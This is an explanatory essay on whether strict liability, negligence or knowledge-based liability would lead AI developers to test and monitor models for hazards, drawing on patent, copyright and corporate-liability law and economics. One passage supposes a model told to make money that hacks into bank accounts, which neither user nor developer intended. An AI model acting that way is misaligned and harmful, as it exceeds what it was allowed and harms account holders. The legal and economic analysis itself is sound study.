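# Strict liability or liability only for what a company knew: which makes AI developers look harder for harm?

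## What do the two rules say, and what counts as knowing?

When someone misuses an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the model malfunctions, and another person is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the company that developed the model owes damages. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused, whatever care it took and whatever it knew. Under knowledge-based liability, it pays only if it knew of the hazard or the wrongful use. Negligence lies between the two. Under that rule, the company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, which can include failing to look for a risk. The rule also affects what companies do before anyone gets hurt, because a company liable only for what it knew may prefer not to find out about hazards.

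### One computer worm under three rules

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into a coding assistant. One of the assistant's customers uses it to write a computer worm, which wipes the records of a chain of dental clinics and costs them $4 million. The customer could not have written the worm alone and has since disappeared, so the clinics sue the company that trained the model. That company never tested whether the model would write such code. A two-week test would have shown that it would. (The example is a variant of one that van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) use in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.)

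Under strict liability, the clinics win if they can prove that the model contributed to their loss. That may be hard, since victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The clinics do not have to prove anything about tests or safeguards.

Under negligence, a court asks what a reasonably careful developer would have done. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as strong evidence of carelessness. The clinics therefore have a good case if other companies routinely run this test, and a weaker one if nobody does. Under knowledge-based liability, the company wins because nobody there knew that the model would write a worm or what this customer was up to.

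If the company had run the test, seen the result and released the model anyway, it would owe the same $4 million under strict liability and would almost certainly have to pay under negligence. It would now have to pay under knowledge-based liability too, and the clinics' best evidence would be the company's own test report. If the company had instead tested carefully and the test had missed the problem, it would have to pay only under strict liability.

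A company that finds the problem and fixes it escapes under every rule, because no worm gets written. So knowledge-based liability does not punish testing as such. It punishes testing and then doing nothing, and the temptation not to test is greatest where the company expects a fix to be expensive. (How an American court would decide the clinics' suit today is unsettled.)

### Whose wrong is it?

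The clinics could sue several parties. The developer is the company that trained the model and made it available. The deployer is the software firm that used the model in a product. One company can be both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot. The customer who wrote the worm most plainly did wrong but is the least likely to pay damages.

The worm is a case of misuse, meaning harm that a person causes by using a model wrongfully. Failure is harm from a model behaving badly when nobody meant it to. van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Knowing about misuse mostly means knowing what a person is doing or plans to do, while knowing about failure means knowing how the model behaves.

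Lawyers also distinguish direct liability, for one's own wrong, from secondary liability, for someone else's. Failure usually raises direct liability, because there is no other wrongdoer. Misuse can raise either. The clinics could argue that the developer is secondarily liable for its customer's crime, or that it is directly liable for its own negligence in selling a model without safeguards, even though someone else used the model to cause the harm. The framing can matter a great deal, because American patent and copyright law tends to require proof of a guilty mind for secondary liability but not for direct liability.

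### From "should have known" to "meant to"

How harsh a knowledge-based rule is depends on what a court accepts as knowledge. The weakest version is constructive knowledge, where the court treats a defendant that should have known as if it did know. The developer that ran no test could have constructive knowledge of the worm problem if any competent developer would have found it. This is negligence, or very close to it. The law professor Jonathan Masur, in *Patent Liability Rules as Search Rules* (2011), proposed replacing one of patent law's knowledge requirements with a negligence standard based on whether the firm "knew or reasonably should have known". A company gains little by staying ignorant under such a test.

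Recklessness and willful blindness rank above constructive knowledge. The US Supreme Court distinguished the three in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (Yeh, 2011) sets out the Court's definitions. A negligent defendant should have known of a risk but did not. A reckless defendant "merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk". A willfully blind defendant believes there is a high probability that some fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The Court held that willful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge. Justice Kennedy dissented, objecting that willful blindness "is not knowledge".

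Both halves of that test are demanding. The appeals court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard because it covered defendants who knew only of a risk and did not require any active effort to stay ignorant. In AI, a developer that never gets round to testing whether its model can write worms is not willfully blind. It probably is if its safety staff warn that the model very probably writes worms and its managers then cancel the test so that there will be no result. Many ordinary failures to look for harm fall between these two cases, and willful blindness does not cover them.

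Actual knowledge means that the defendant was in fact aware of the danger or infringement, though the parties can still dispute exactly what it was aware of. In *Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (2016), the US Supreme Court describes a component maker, Pulse, that received two letters offering it a licence to a rival's patents. A Pulse engineer concluded that the patents were invalid, and the company kept selling. Pulse knew of the patents but had at least some reason to think it was doing nothing wrong. An AI developer could be in the same position if it read a bad test result but decided that its safeguards would hold.

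Intent is the highest level, above knowledge. A defendant can know that its product will be used to do wrong without intending it, and in 2026 the Supreme Court decided two cases on that difference. *Cox v. Sony* involved an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music, and *Hikma v. Amarin* involved a generic drug that doctors could prescribe for a use still under patent. *How the Supreme Court Unified Patent and Copyright Inducement Standards*, by the law firm Fish & Richardson, describes Cox, which won, as knowing about the piracy but not intending it. In *Hikma* the Court accepted that generic drug makers "surely know" of infringing uses but still required active encouragement. By that standard, a developer that keeps selling its model while aware that some customers use it to write worms has knowledge without intent, while one that advertises its model to criminals has both.

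### Some users, or this user?

A developer with ten million users can be sure that some of them mean harm. Almost every company with many customers has this kind of general knowledge. Specific knowledge is awareness that a particular user is doing a particular wrong, for instance because an abuse report names the account. If general knowledge is enough for liability, a knowledge-based rule covers nearly every large developer from the day of release and works much like strict liability. If only specific knowledge counts, the developer can be liable only after someone has identified a user who is doing wrong.

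*Cox* involved both kinds of knowledge. The provider served millions of customers, and a monitoring company had notified it of more than 160,000 instances of alleged piracy linked to subscribers' internet addresses, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) summary. Even this knowledge was less specific than it sounds, because an address identifies an account rather than a person, and a notice only alleges piracy. The patent cases leave a similar gap. Yeh observes that *Global-Tech* left open whether a defendant must know of one specific patent or only of a high probability that some patent exists.

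When a model fails, specific knowledge means knowing about a particular defect rather than a particular user. A developer has general knowledge if it knows that language models sometimes invent drug doses, and specific knowledge if it knows that one model gives ten times the safe dose of one drug. It can find such a defect by testing before release. It can't find out before release which customer will write a worm, because it has no customers yet. So a rule that required specific knowledge of a user's misuse would make a developer's logs and abuse reports far more dangerous to it in court than its pre-release tests.

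### Why patents and copyright are a useful comparison

The best evidence would come from comparing AI developers under strict liability with those under knowledge-based liability, but no country has applied both rules to them for long enough. American intellectual property law has applied both for decades, sometimes to the same patent and the same product.

Under the U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section, anyone who makes, uses, sells, offers to sell or imports a patented invention without permission infringes. This rule does not mention knowledge, and a company that came up with the same invention independently is still liable. Two paragraphs later, someone who sells a special component for the invention is liable only if they act "knowing the same to be especially made" for infringement. Copyright has a similar split. The law firm Thompson Coburn explains in *Supreme Court Confirms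 Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) that direct infringement does not require proof of intent, while contributory infringement does. The copyright rows for secondary liability and higher damages below follow the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

| Claim | What the defendant did | State of mind required |
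|---|---|---|
| Direct patent infringement | Made, used, sold, offered or imported the invention | None |
| Contributory patent infringement | Sold a component specially made for infringing | Knowledge of the patent and of the infringement |
| Induced patent infringement | Actively encouraged someone else to infringe | Knowledge or willful blindness |
| Higher patent damages (up to triple) | Infringed in an egregious way | Typically willful: intentional or knowing |
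| Direct copyright infringement | Copied the work without permission | None |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | Profited directly from infringement it could have supervised and stopped | None |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Induced infringement or supplied a service tailored to it | Intent |
| Higher copyright damages (up to $150,000 per work instead of $30,000) | Infringed | Willfulness |

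Induced patent infringement requires more than knowledge. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) lists three elements: direct infringement by someone else, the inducer's knowledge that the acts infringe, and active steps to encourage them.

Masur explains how this split affects whether companies search for patents. A manufacturer that infringes directly can owe damages for up to six years of past sales, including sales made before it had heard of the patent, so it has a reason to look for patents early. A component supplier owes nothing for sales made before it learned of the patent. Masur predicts from these incentives, not from observation, that suppliers without expensive specialised equipment at stake will not search at all, and may arrange with their customers not to be told. The prediction also predates *Global-Tech*, which made such arrangements riskier. Patent law is still worth studying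 because, as Masur points out, defendants in most accident law cannot escape liability by being ignorant, so there are few other places to watch companies respond to a rule that lets them.

The comparison is imperfect because direct patent infringement is not a pure case of strict liability. The higher damages depend on what the infringer knew at the time. In a dispute over surgical cleaning devices that the Supreme Court of the United States decided together with *Halo*, the trial court had raised an award of about $76 million to more than $228 million because the infringement was willful. An appeals court overturned the increase, and the Supreme Court sent the question back. A manufacturer that searches for patents therefore lowers its risk of infringing by accident but raises its risk of triple damages if it finds a patent and carries on. Under the act of 1793 that first introduced increased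 damages, tripling was mandatory in every successful suit. Congress made it discretionary in 1836, and the Court later explained the change by the "injustice" of treating an ignorant infringer like a deliberate pirate.

Copyright's rule for contributory infringement has also changed. Until *Cox* required intent in March 2026, many lower courts asked whether a defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Before then, online companies mostly operated under that knowledge-based test.

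Lynda Oswald, a professor of business law, argues in *The "Strict Liability" of Direct Patent Infringement* (2017) that the label is misleading, and traces it to a single appeals court decision of 1995. Early American courts treated infringement as a trespass on property, whereas modern strict liability grew out of policy judgments about dangerous products and activities. Oswald does not dispute that direct infringers are liable regardless of what they knew, which is what matters for the question of who searches. The objection has more force against using patent law to argue that strict liability is fair to AI developers, because a patent owner's claim rests on owning something, while the dental clinics' claim rests on having been hurt.

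### Search, monitoring and avoidance

Companies can respond to a liability rule in many ways, through insurance, contracts and prices among others. Three responses bear most directly on whether anyone finds a danger in time:

- Search is looking for a risk or a conflicting right before acting, as when a manufacturer checks for patents; for an AI model it means evaluation before release.
- Monitoring is watching how people use a product after release, as when a video site scans uploads; for an AI model it means reviewing usage logs and abuse reports.
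- Avoidance is steering clear of liability, either by withdrawing, restricting or redesigning the product or by staying ignorant; for an AI model it can mean blocking requests for malware, or never testing whether the model would answer them.

Blocking malware requests would have protected the dental clinics, but skipping the test would have protected only the developer, and only under a rule that excuses it for not knowing.

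## Why would a liability rule change how hard a company looks for risks?

A company deciding whether to test a model weighs the price of the test against the money the test would save. Much of that money is damages the company would otherwise have to pay, so the amount saved depends on the liability rule.

### A $2 million test

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 10% chance of containing a hazard. If the hazard is there, it will do $100 million of harm to outsiders. A test costs $2 million, never gives a false alarm, and finds an existing hazard 80% of the time. Once the company knows about the hazard, it can spend $5 million to remove it. Assume that victims can always trace the harm to the company and that the company can pay in full.

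The company is risk-neutral, which means it cares only about its expected costs. These are what it would pay on average if it faced the same decision many times. It therefore treats a 10% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $10 million. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) compares liability rules under the same assumption.

Under strict liability, releasing the model untested costs the company $10 million on average. If it tests, it pays $2 million for the test. There is an 8% chance that the hazard exists and the test finds it, and the $5 million fix then adds $0.4 million on average. There is a 2% chance that the hazard exists and the test misses it, which adds another $2 million. The total is $4.4 million, so the company tests. (If it could install the fix blind, without knowing whether there was anything to fix, that would cost $5 million, slightly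 more than testing.)

Now suppose the company pays only if it knew about the hazard. Releasing the model untested costs it nothing. Testing costs $2.4 million, including the occasional fix, and the company owes nothing for a hazard the test misses, because nobody there knew about it. So the company does not test. If it learned of the hazard anyway, the company would fix it at once, because a $5 million fix costs much less than $100 million in liability.

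Under negligence, a company's incentive to test depends on whether courts treat skipping the test as careless. If they do, releasing without testing costs the company $10 million on average, while testing costs $2.4 million, because a company that tests properly but misses the hazard is not careless and so is not liable. If they don't, releasing without testing costs $0 and testing still costs $2.4 million, the same as under an actual-knowledge rule.

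The same comparison works for any numbers. Let p be the chance that the hazard exists, H the harm it would do, c the cost of the test, d the chance that the test finds the hazard and f the cost of the fix, with f smaller than H.

| Rule | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | The company tests if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | pH = $10m | c + pdf + p(1 − d)H = $4.4m | c < pd(H − f) |
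| Actual knowledge | $0 | c + pdf = $2.4m | never |
| Negligence, if skipping the test is a fault | pH = $10m | c + pdf = $2.4m | c < p(H − df) |
| Negligence, if it is not | $0 | c + pdf = $2.4m | never |

With these numbers, a company under strict liability would pay up to $7.6 million for the test. That is also the most the test is worth to everyone together, since the company pays for all the harm and all the precautions. Under the stricter version of negligence, it would pay up to $9.6 million, because a company that tests no longer pays for harm from the hazards its test misses. If this rule required a $9 million test, the company would buy it, spending $9.4 million on the test and fixes to avoid an expected $10 million in liability. Including the remaining harm, the total cost would be $11.4 million. A court that calculated correctly would not find it careless to skip a $9 million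 test, so companies overspend only if courts demand too much.

If the fix cost $50 million instead of $5 million, a company under the actual-knowledge rule would save $6 million by not testing, up from $2.4 million. Under strict liability, testing would cost the company $8 million, still less than the $10 million cost of releasing the model untested.

"Never" in the table is too strong for a real company, which loses more than legal damages when its product hurts people. Suppose a disaster would also cost the developer some amount R in lost customers. It would then test even under the actual-knowledge rule if c < pd(R − f), which here requires R to exceed $30 million. A developer may therefore test a great deal under a lenient liability rule because it is worried about its sales, so we can infer little about the rule's effect from the fact that it tests.

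### How would a court know what the company could have found?

The two negligence rows differ only in how a court treats a test the company never ran. Shavell argues that courts are badly placed to judge whether a company should have investigated a risk, because they have to work out how likely the investigation was to succeed when the company could have started it, how valuable success would have been, and what the investigation would have cost. Courts will make mistakes, and companies will respond to the mistakes they expect. A company may do too much research if it can't tell how much a court will consider enough, or pass up a research opportunity if it thinks a court will never hear of it.

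Shavell's example is a drug company that could have developed a substitute without a harmful side effect. If the company starts work on the substitute and gives up, that early work may convince a court that the substitute was possible, whereas there may be no such evidence if it never starts. Our developer could face the same problem with a cheap pilot test. An ambiguous result would help the plaintiffs argue that the developer should have paid for the full test, so running the pilot could move it from the last row of the table to the row above. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a similar fear in cybersecurity, where companies bury the findings of investigations after attacks to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

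Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide how much searching was reasonable. The company pays for the harm however much it searched, so it has a strong incentive to work out for itself how much to search.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise Shavell (1992), *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, and a 1992 article by Kaplow and Shavell. In these models, injurers do not know how severe a risk they are creating, and they can pay to find out before they decide how careful to be. Both articles conclude that strict liability leads injurers to acquire the right amount of information and then to take the right amount of care. They differ on negligence. Kaplow and Shavell argue that it gives injurers too much reason to get informed, because anyone who meets the standard of care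 escapes liability altogether. Shavell (1992) compares several negligence rules, some based only on the care taken and others also on the decision to become informed, and concludes that the outcome depends on the details of the rule.

These results assume that injurers are risk-neutral and uninsured. Bajtelsmit and Thistle instead assume that injurers dislike risk and can buy liability insurance at a fair price. An uninformed injurer pays a premium based on the average risk, while an informed one pays according to what it has learned, so getting informed is a gamble that could raise its premium. They call this classification risk. They show that once insurance is available, an injurer may prefer not to know its risk under strict liability as well as under negligence, even if the information is free.

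How much this matters depends on how much a bad test result could cost the company. In our example, an untested developer under strict liability would pay a fair premium of $10 million. A developer that tested and found the hazard would spend $7 million on the test and the fix. One that tested and found nothing would spend about $4.2 million on the test and a much cheaper policy. Testing costs less in both cases, so even a very cautious company would do it. If the fix cost $12 million, a company that found the hazard would pay $14 million, more than the $10 million premium. But testing would still cut its costs by about half on average, and only an extremely cautious company would turn that down. Insurance is a bigger threat to testing if insurers can't tell which developers have tested, or don't charge them less for it.

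Requiring companies to tell the public about risks can discourage them from looking for those risks, much as knowledge-based liability can, because a company can't be made to reveal a test result it doesn't have. Polinsky and Shavell note that disclosure requirements, and liability for failing to disclose, reduce companies' incentive to acquire the information.

Strict liability also affects whether a company releases a product. In one of Shavell's examples, a product costs 12 to make with proper care and causes another 3 in expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, a careful company doesn't pay for that harm, so it sells the product at 12, and a customer who values it at 13 buys it even though the full cost is 15. Under strict liability the price is 15 and that customer doesn't buy it. Now suppose our developer's model were worth only $3 million in total. Under a negligence rule that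 required testing, the developer would test the model and release it, at a cost to itself of $2.4 million. Under strict liability it would face $4.4 million and withdraw the model, which is the better outcome because the total cost, including harm, exceeds the model's value. But if a model is worth far more to its users than the developer can charge them, a developer that pays for all the harm may withdraw it even though people would be better off having it.

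### Searching for a better fix

The developer in our example knows how to remove the hazard once it finds it. Often, though, a company knows roughly what could go wrong but not whether a better safeguard exists. A developer might have a filter that blocks most requests for malware, but not know whether a different training method would block nearly all of them without annoying legitimate programmers. It can find out only by spending money on research that may fail.

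*Strict Liability and Negligence with Search for Precautionary Measures* (Baumann and Friehe, 2021) models this situation. Everyone in the model knows of one technology that provides a basic level of care. A better one may exist, and injurers, victims or both can pay to look for it. The paper compares strict liability and negligence by their total social costs.

Strict liability can produce lower costs than negligence when the superior technology is moderately likely to exist and searching for it is expensive, which Baumann and Friehe expect in new and complex activities. Negligence does better when the superior technology is very likely or very unlikely to exist, or when searching is cheap, as they expect in well-established activities.

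This result is less favourable to strict liability than Shavell's, perhaps partly because victims can search too. The dental clinics might have looked for a better way to back up their records, but a clinic that expects full compensation has less reason to look.

Testing and safeguarding general-purpose AI models looks more like a new and complex activity than a well-established one, so the result gives some support to strict liability for developers. That support is limited, because Baumann and Friehe show only that strict liability *can* do better under these conditions, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of finding a much better safeguard is moderate or very low. The answer may also differ between hazards. For example, a developer can check with little effort whether an existing filter stops a known trick for getting round it, and for that kind of search Baumann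 and Friehe's results favour negligence.

### Why would a supplier stop looking?

Companies that sell to other companies have a further reason not to search, which Masur explains with a model of a patent dispute among four parties. One owns a patent but makes nothing. A producer assembles circuit boards that may infringe the patent. One supplier sells the producer its chips, and another makes the transistors in those chips. Finding out that the patent exists costs money, and so does finding out that the circuit boards exist.

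A producer that can pay damages has reason to search early for patents it might infringe, because it would be liable for past sales. Also, if it builds a production line before the patent owner turns up, the owner can threaten to shut the line down and so charge more for a license. Economists call this holdup.

Patent owners have to do some searching too. If they never looked for infringing products, producers would not fear getting caught and would stop looking for patents. Each side therefore does part of the searching and hopes the other will do the rest. Little of this effort is duplicated, because producers search patents while owners search products.

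The producer can have another company do its share of the search. If most of the relevant patents cover transistors, the second supplier probably knows them best. It can promise to cover the other two companies' losses from infringement, do the search itself and charge for the service. Strict liability for one company can therefore lead another company that is better at searching to do the search. The same could happen with AI if a deployer that had to pay for failures bought testing from the developer along with the model.

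A producer that nobody can usefully sue has no reason to search, because it has nothing to lose. It may be bankrupt, out of reach abroad, or a private person infringing at home. In one case Masur cites, the direct infringers were individual users of a calendar function in Microsoft's software.

The patent owner can still sue the two suppliers. Since they owe nothing until they know of both the patent and the missing licence, they don't search either. Masur adds that the producer might copy an invention from a patent and pass the specifications to its supplier without saying where they came from. The supplier would get the business and the producer would get its parts, at the patent owner's expense.

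The patent owner now has to do all the searching, and in Masur's view owners are usually worse at it than producers. Patents are in a searchable database but products are not, and an infringing feature may be invisible from the outside. In one case about a golf ball coating, identifying the formula required a difficult chemical analysis. Owners also cannot tell in advance which producers will turn out to be bankrupt, so they have to search more widely in general, including among producers that could pay.

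A supplier that must spend heavily before starting production is in a different position. Masur imagines a first supplier choosing between two components. Component A would earn it $1,000 a year for five years, and component B $900 a year. Each requires $2,000 of equipment that can't be used to make the other. A patent covers the product that uses component A.

If the supplier finds the patent before buying anything, A is worth $3,000 to it after the cost of the equipment and B is worth $2,500. It would pay at most $500 for a licence, because at a higher price it would make B instead.

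If the supplier learns of the patent after buying the equipment for A, it can carry on and earn $5,000 or switch to B and earn $2,500 after paying for new equipment. It would now pay up to $2,500 for the same licence. Searching early could therefore save it as much as $2,000, though the expected saving is smaller because the patent owner may never find it. Masur concludes that suppliers with this kind of investment at risk will search a fair amount even though the law excuses them for not knowing. Their customer won't help much, because a bankrupt producer prefers its suppliers not to know about patents. A supplier that is worried about patents will raise its prices.

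A developer liable only for what it knew would resemble the supplier, and the customer who wrote the worm and disappeared would resemble the bankrupt producer. However, patent owners search harder when suppliers stop searching for patents, whereas the dental clinics cannot take over when a developer stops testing its model. They have no access to the model before its release and no idea that it will ever affect them, so the testing may not happen at all. Sunk costs could still give the developer some reason to test, as they give the supplier some reason to search. A developer about to build ten products around a model would want to know beforehand whether it might have to withdraw it.

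Under the negligence standard that Masur proposes, suppliers would have to search. A supplier could instead pay a better-placed customer to do it, although a bankrupt customer might not look very hard. Masur also expects that patent owners would bring many more lawsuits, that prices would probably rise, and that suppliers would have to investigate their customers' finances to see who would end up paying. An existing exception for ordinary components with substantial non-infringing uses would protect many suppliers, but Masur still offers only a suggestion about search, not a complete case for the change.

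Masur is also unsure how much a company's failure to search for patents matters when it came up with the patented invention independently. The company did not need the patent to make its invention, so society may lose little if the patent owner goes unpaid. That doubt does not apply to a developer that skips a safety test, because the people its model injures are hurt whether or not the developer copied anyone.

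### Which side can search more cheaply?

Masur thinks that companies can usually find patents more cheaply than patent owners can find products. In *The Reciprocity of Search* (2013), the law professor Tun-Jen Chiang doubts the general assumption that companies should do the searching. About two million patents were in force at the time, and thousands of them could cover a single product. If a few large, well-known companies dominate an industry while thousands of obscure inventors hold the patents, it is easier for the inventors to find the companies.

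Chiang borrows the idea from the economics of accidents. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that when a car hits a pedestrian, both could have prevented the accident, the driver by slowing down and the pedestrian by walking more carefully. Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, added that the law should put the duty on whichever of them could prevent it at lower cost. Chiang applies the same reasoning to patent searches. Critics who show that companies cannot check every patent have considered only half the problem, because patent owners might still be able to find the companies.

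Chiang proposes a defence of "contributory search", modelled on the older rule that barred careless accident victims from recovering damages. A company that had infringed a patent could escape liability by showing that the patent owner could have found the company more cheaply than the company could have found the patent. Nobody would need to decide in advance which side could search more cheaply. Each side would know that a court might later decide it was the cheaper searcher, so each would do whatever searching was worthwhile as a precaution.

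Chiang concedes that no statute provides such a defence and that courts would have to decide it case by case. The patent act already requires patent owners to give notice to producers, but courts have read that provision narrowly. Reading it more broadly would be a more practical alternative and would move some of the burden to patent owners, though Chiang has to answer the objection that owners might send companies too many notices.

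Masur had also discussed searches by patent owners, but Chiang says the two arguments differ in timing. Masur's owners are mostly looking for companies that already infringe. Chiang wants the patent owner and the company to find each other before the company builds anything, because afterwards it is too late to negotiate a fair price. Similarly, if you build a house on land that you forgot to buy, the owner can charge you for the house as well as the land.

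The disagreement between them is partly over the factual question of which search costs less, and the answer may well differ between industries. For AI models it probably differs between hazards. Before release, nobody else can test a model without the developer's cooperation. But a hospital that uses the model to summarise patient records may be better placed to notice that it confuses two drugs with similar names, because the hospital has the records and the pharmacists. Putting the whole duty to search on the developer would therefore leave out hazards that the hospital could find cheaply, while putting it all on the hospital would mean discovering some hazards only after the model was in use.

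### When monitoring exposes the company's own wrongs

So far strict liability has mostly encouraged companies to look for risks, but it can discourage them once a product is in use. Testing before release finds hazards while the company can still prevent the harm, whereas monitoring after release may reveal harm that has already happened and that the company then has to pay for.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines this problem for companies whose employees break the law. American companies have traditionally faced vicarious liability for such wrongs. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) defines vicarious liability as the strict liability of a principal for an agent's misconduct. If a sales manager fixes prices, the company is liable even if it had forbidden price fixing.

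A company can reduce misconduct by its employees in two main ways. It can take what Arlen and Kraakman call preventive measures, which make misconduct harder or less profitable, such as introducing financial controls or raising the pay of honest managers. These do not affect the chance that the authorities will catch whatever misconduct remains. It can also take policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make wrongdoers more likely to be punished. That deters employees, but it also makes the company itself more likely to have to pay.

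Suppose that customers of an AI developer cause ten incidents a year, each doing $10 million of harm, and that the developer is strictly liable for all of them. Outsiders manage to trace two of the ten to its model, so it pays $20 million. For $1 million a year it could monitor its users. Monitoring would scare off four of the ten wrongdoers, but the developer's records would reveal the source of the other six incidents. It would then pay $60 million in damages. Monitoring would prevent $40 million of harm and make the company $41 million worse off, so it would rather not monitor. (The numbers are invented, and customers are not employees. The argument needs only a company that pays for other people's wrongs and whose own monitoring brings them to light.)

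Raising the damages alone does not solve the problem. Since outsiders trace only one incident in five, a natural correction is to charge five times the harm, or $50 million per incident. A developer that did not monitor would then pay $100 million a year, which equals the harm its customers do. But a developer that did monitor would pay $50 million for each of six incidents, or $300 million.

Arlen and Kraakman propose a remedy they call a composite regime. Penalties start high but are lower for a company that has monitored, investigated and reported as it should. That company still owes the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a developer's monitoring reveals every incident, that probability is one, so the developer owes only the harm.

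| Damages per traced incident | Yearly bill without monitoring | Yearly bill with monitoring, including its $1m cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10m for everyone | $20m | $61m |
| $50m for everyone | $100m | $301m |
| $50m, cut to $10m for a company that monitors | $100m | $61m |

Only in the last row does the developer save money by monitoring.

Arlen and Kraakman argue that a company that has done everything right should still pay the $60 million, for the same reason Shavell gives in his argument about prices. If monitoring wiped out its liability, the developer would spend $1 million a year on monitoring while its customers did $60 million of harm, and it would have little reason to ask whether the service was worth offering. A rule based only on duties gets companies to perform those duties but lets them ignore any harm that remains.

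Liability also makes a company's threat to investigate misconduct more believable. A company may make this threat but lose interest once misconduct has happened, because by then an investigation only costs money. Employees can anticipate this, so they have more reason to take the threat seriously if the company will pay a larger penalty for failing to investigate.

Setting the penalties is difficult because a court or regulator has to know how likely detection is with and without monitoring. It also has to judge whether the monitoring was any good, which brings back some of the problems that Shavell found in negligence. Arlen and Kraakman concluded that neither of two existing approaches gave companies adequate reason to monitor, investigate and report. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes, and by the end of 1996 at least 18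 states gave some legal protection to companies' audits of their own environmental violations.

Plain strict liability has a related weakness when companies can spend money on escaping liability instead of on safety. *Precaution v. avoidance* compares the rules for injurers who can invest in both, and finds that negligence works better. Under negligence, a careful company has less to gain from hiding evidence because being careful is enough to protect it.

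Under strict liability, an AI developer's incentive to monitor its users depends largely on how quickly the monitoring works. The developer benefits from logs that let it close an account before a worm spreads. If the logs only show afterwards whose model wrote the worm, the developer is better off without them, unless the law reduces the damages it owes when it has kept logs.

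## Do companies search for patents and copyrights before they build or publish?

Manufacturers are strictly liable for patent infringement, which gives them a reason to search for patents before they build anything, but a manufacturer that finds a patent and carries on risks triple damages. For decades American lawyers, especially in electronics and software, have advised companies not to look, so as to avoid the triple damages. Publishers and film producers also face strict liability, yet they routinely look for the owners of the material they use. Penalties for knowing explain part of this difference, but how hard it is to find and understand the rights probably explains more.

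### Why lawyers told engineers not to read patents

Congress has never said when courts should increase patent damages. Courts came to reserve the increase for willful infringement, and a company can hardly willfully infringe a patent it has never heard of. *An Empirical Study* (Sandrik, 2021) recounts that lawyers therefore told engineers, researchers and computer scientists to ignore patents, so that nobody could later prove the company had known. It quotes the law professor Mark Lemley, who wrote of companies in component industries that "virtually everyone does it".

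The advice made most sense under a rule that the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, laid down in 1983. Underwater Devices owned two patents on laying pipes under water and offered a builder, Morrison-Knudsen, a licence for $200,000. Morrison-Knudsen's in-house lawyer, who did not specialise in patents, wrote an eight-sentence opinion that the patents were invalid, and the builder refused to pay. The trial court ordered it to pay three times the $200,000. The Federal Circuit agreed, holding that anyone with actual notice of a patent had "an affirmative duty to exercise due care" to find out whether they were infringing. That normally meant getting competent legal advice before starting work.

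Courts soon made the duty harsher. If a company produced no lawyer's opinion at trial, courts could infer that it had never asked for one or had received an unfavorable one. A company that read a patent therefore had to buy an opinion and perhaps show it to its opponent, while a company that had read nothing did not. Brickley, in *Shh! Don't Talk to Your Lawyer*, reported on the argument, made in briefs to the patent appeals court, that a scientist who consulted a patent lawyer, at $300 to $600 an hour, could regret it.

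The Federal Circuit abandoned the inference in *Knorr-Bremse* (2004) and the duty itself in *Seagate* (2007). To win higher damages under *Seagate*, a patent owner needed clear and convincing evidence that the company had acted despite an objectively high likelihood of infringing a valid patent, and that it knew or should have known of this risk. Because the likelihood did not depend on what the company had been thinking, the company could escape higher damages if its lawyers came up with a reasonable defence for the trial, even if nobody had thought of it while the infringing products were on sale.

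The Supreme Court ended that defense in *Halo* (2016). Pulse's engineer had spent two hours on Halo's patents before deciding they were invalid. The jury thought it highly probable that Pulse had infringed willfully, but the trial judge applied *Seagate* and refused to raise the damages because Pulse's argument at trial, though it lost, was not baseless. In a companion case about surgical cleaning devices, jurors had heard that the manufacturer "all-but instructed its design team to copy" a competitor's products. The Court told judges to use their discretion and to reserve higher damages for egregious misconduct.

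Even after *Halo*, a court could not increase a company's damages unless the company had known of the patent, as the Federal Circuit soon confirmed. In 2017 a court in California found that Samsung had not willfully infringed one Apple patent before Apple sued, even though it had copied Apple's product, because it had not known that the patent existed.

Knowing about a patent is not enough to bring triple damages, however. IPWatchdog's *CAFC Clarifies Willful Infringement Standard, Reinstating Jury Verdict and Enhanced Damages* (2021) describes a suit in which a jury awarded the research institute SRI about $23.7 million against Cisco, the network equipment maker, and the judge doubled the award. The Federal Circuit eventually restored the doubled award. It explained that infringement need only be deliberate to be willful, but that higher damages are for "wanton, malicious, and bad-faith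 behavior", as quoted by the law firm Finnegan.

What employees write can still hurt a company. Mealey's *Split Federal Circuit Orders New Car Seat Patent Willful Infringement Trial* (2025) reports that a car seat manufacturer must face a new trial because the judge wrongly excluded an email chain that allegedly showed willfulness. Two months later, the Federal Circuit upheld enhanced damages against an electronics manufacturer, according to Mealey's *Willful Infringement, Enhanced Damages Affirmed In Current Converter Patent Fight* (2026). The jury had originally awarded $6.5 million, according to the opinion by Freeman (2026).

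### When does it pay not to know?

The threat of triple damages matters most when a patent is doubtful. Suppose a phone maker's new design has a 20% chance of infringing a valid patent. Ordinary damages would be $10 million, about the median patent award according to Sandrik, and a redesign would cost $3 million.

A company that never finds this patent pays $2 million on average. If it finds the patent and is sure a court would triple the damages, carrying on would cost $6 million on average, so it spends $3 million on the redesign instead. Finding the patent leaves it $1 million worse off, before counting the cost of the search.

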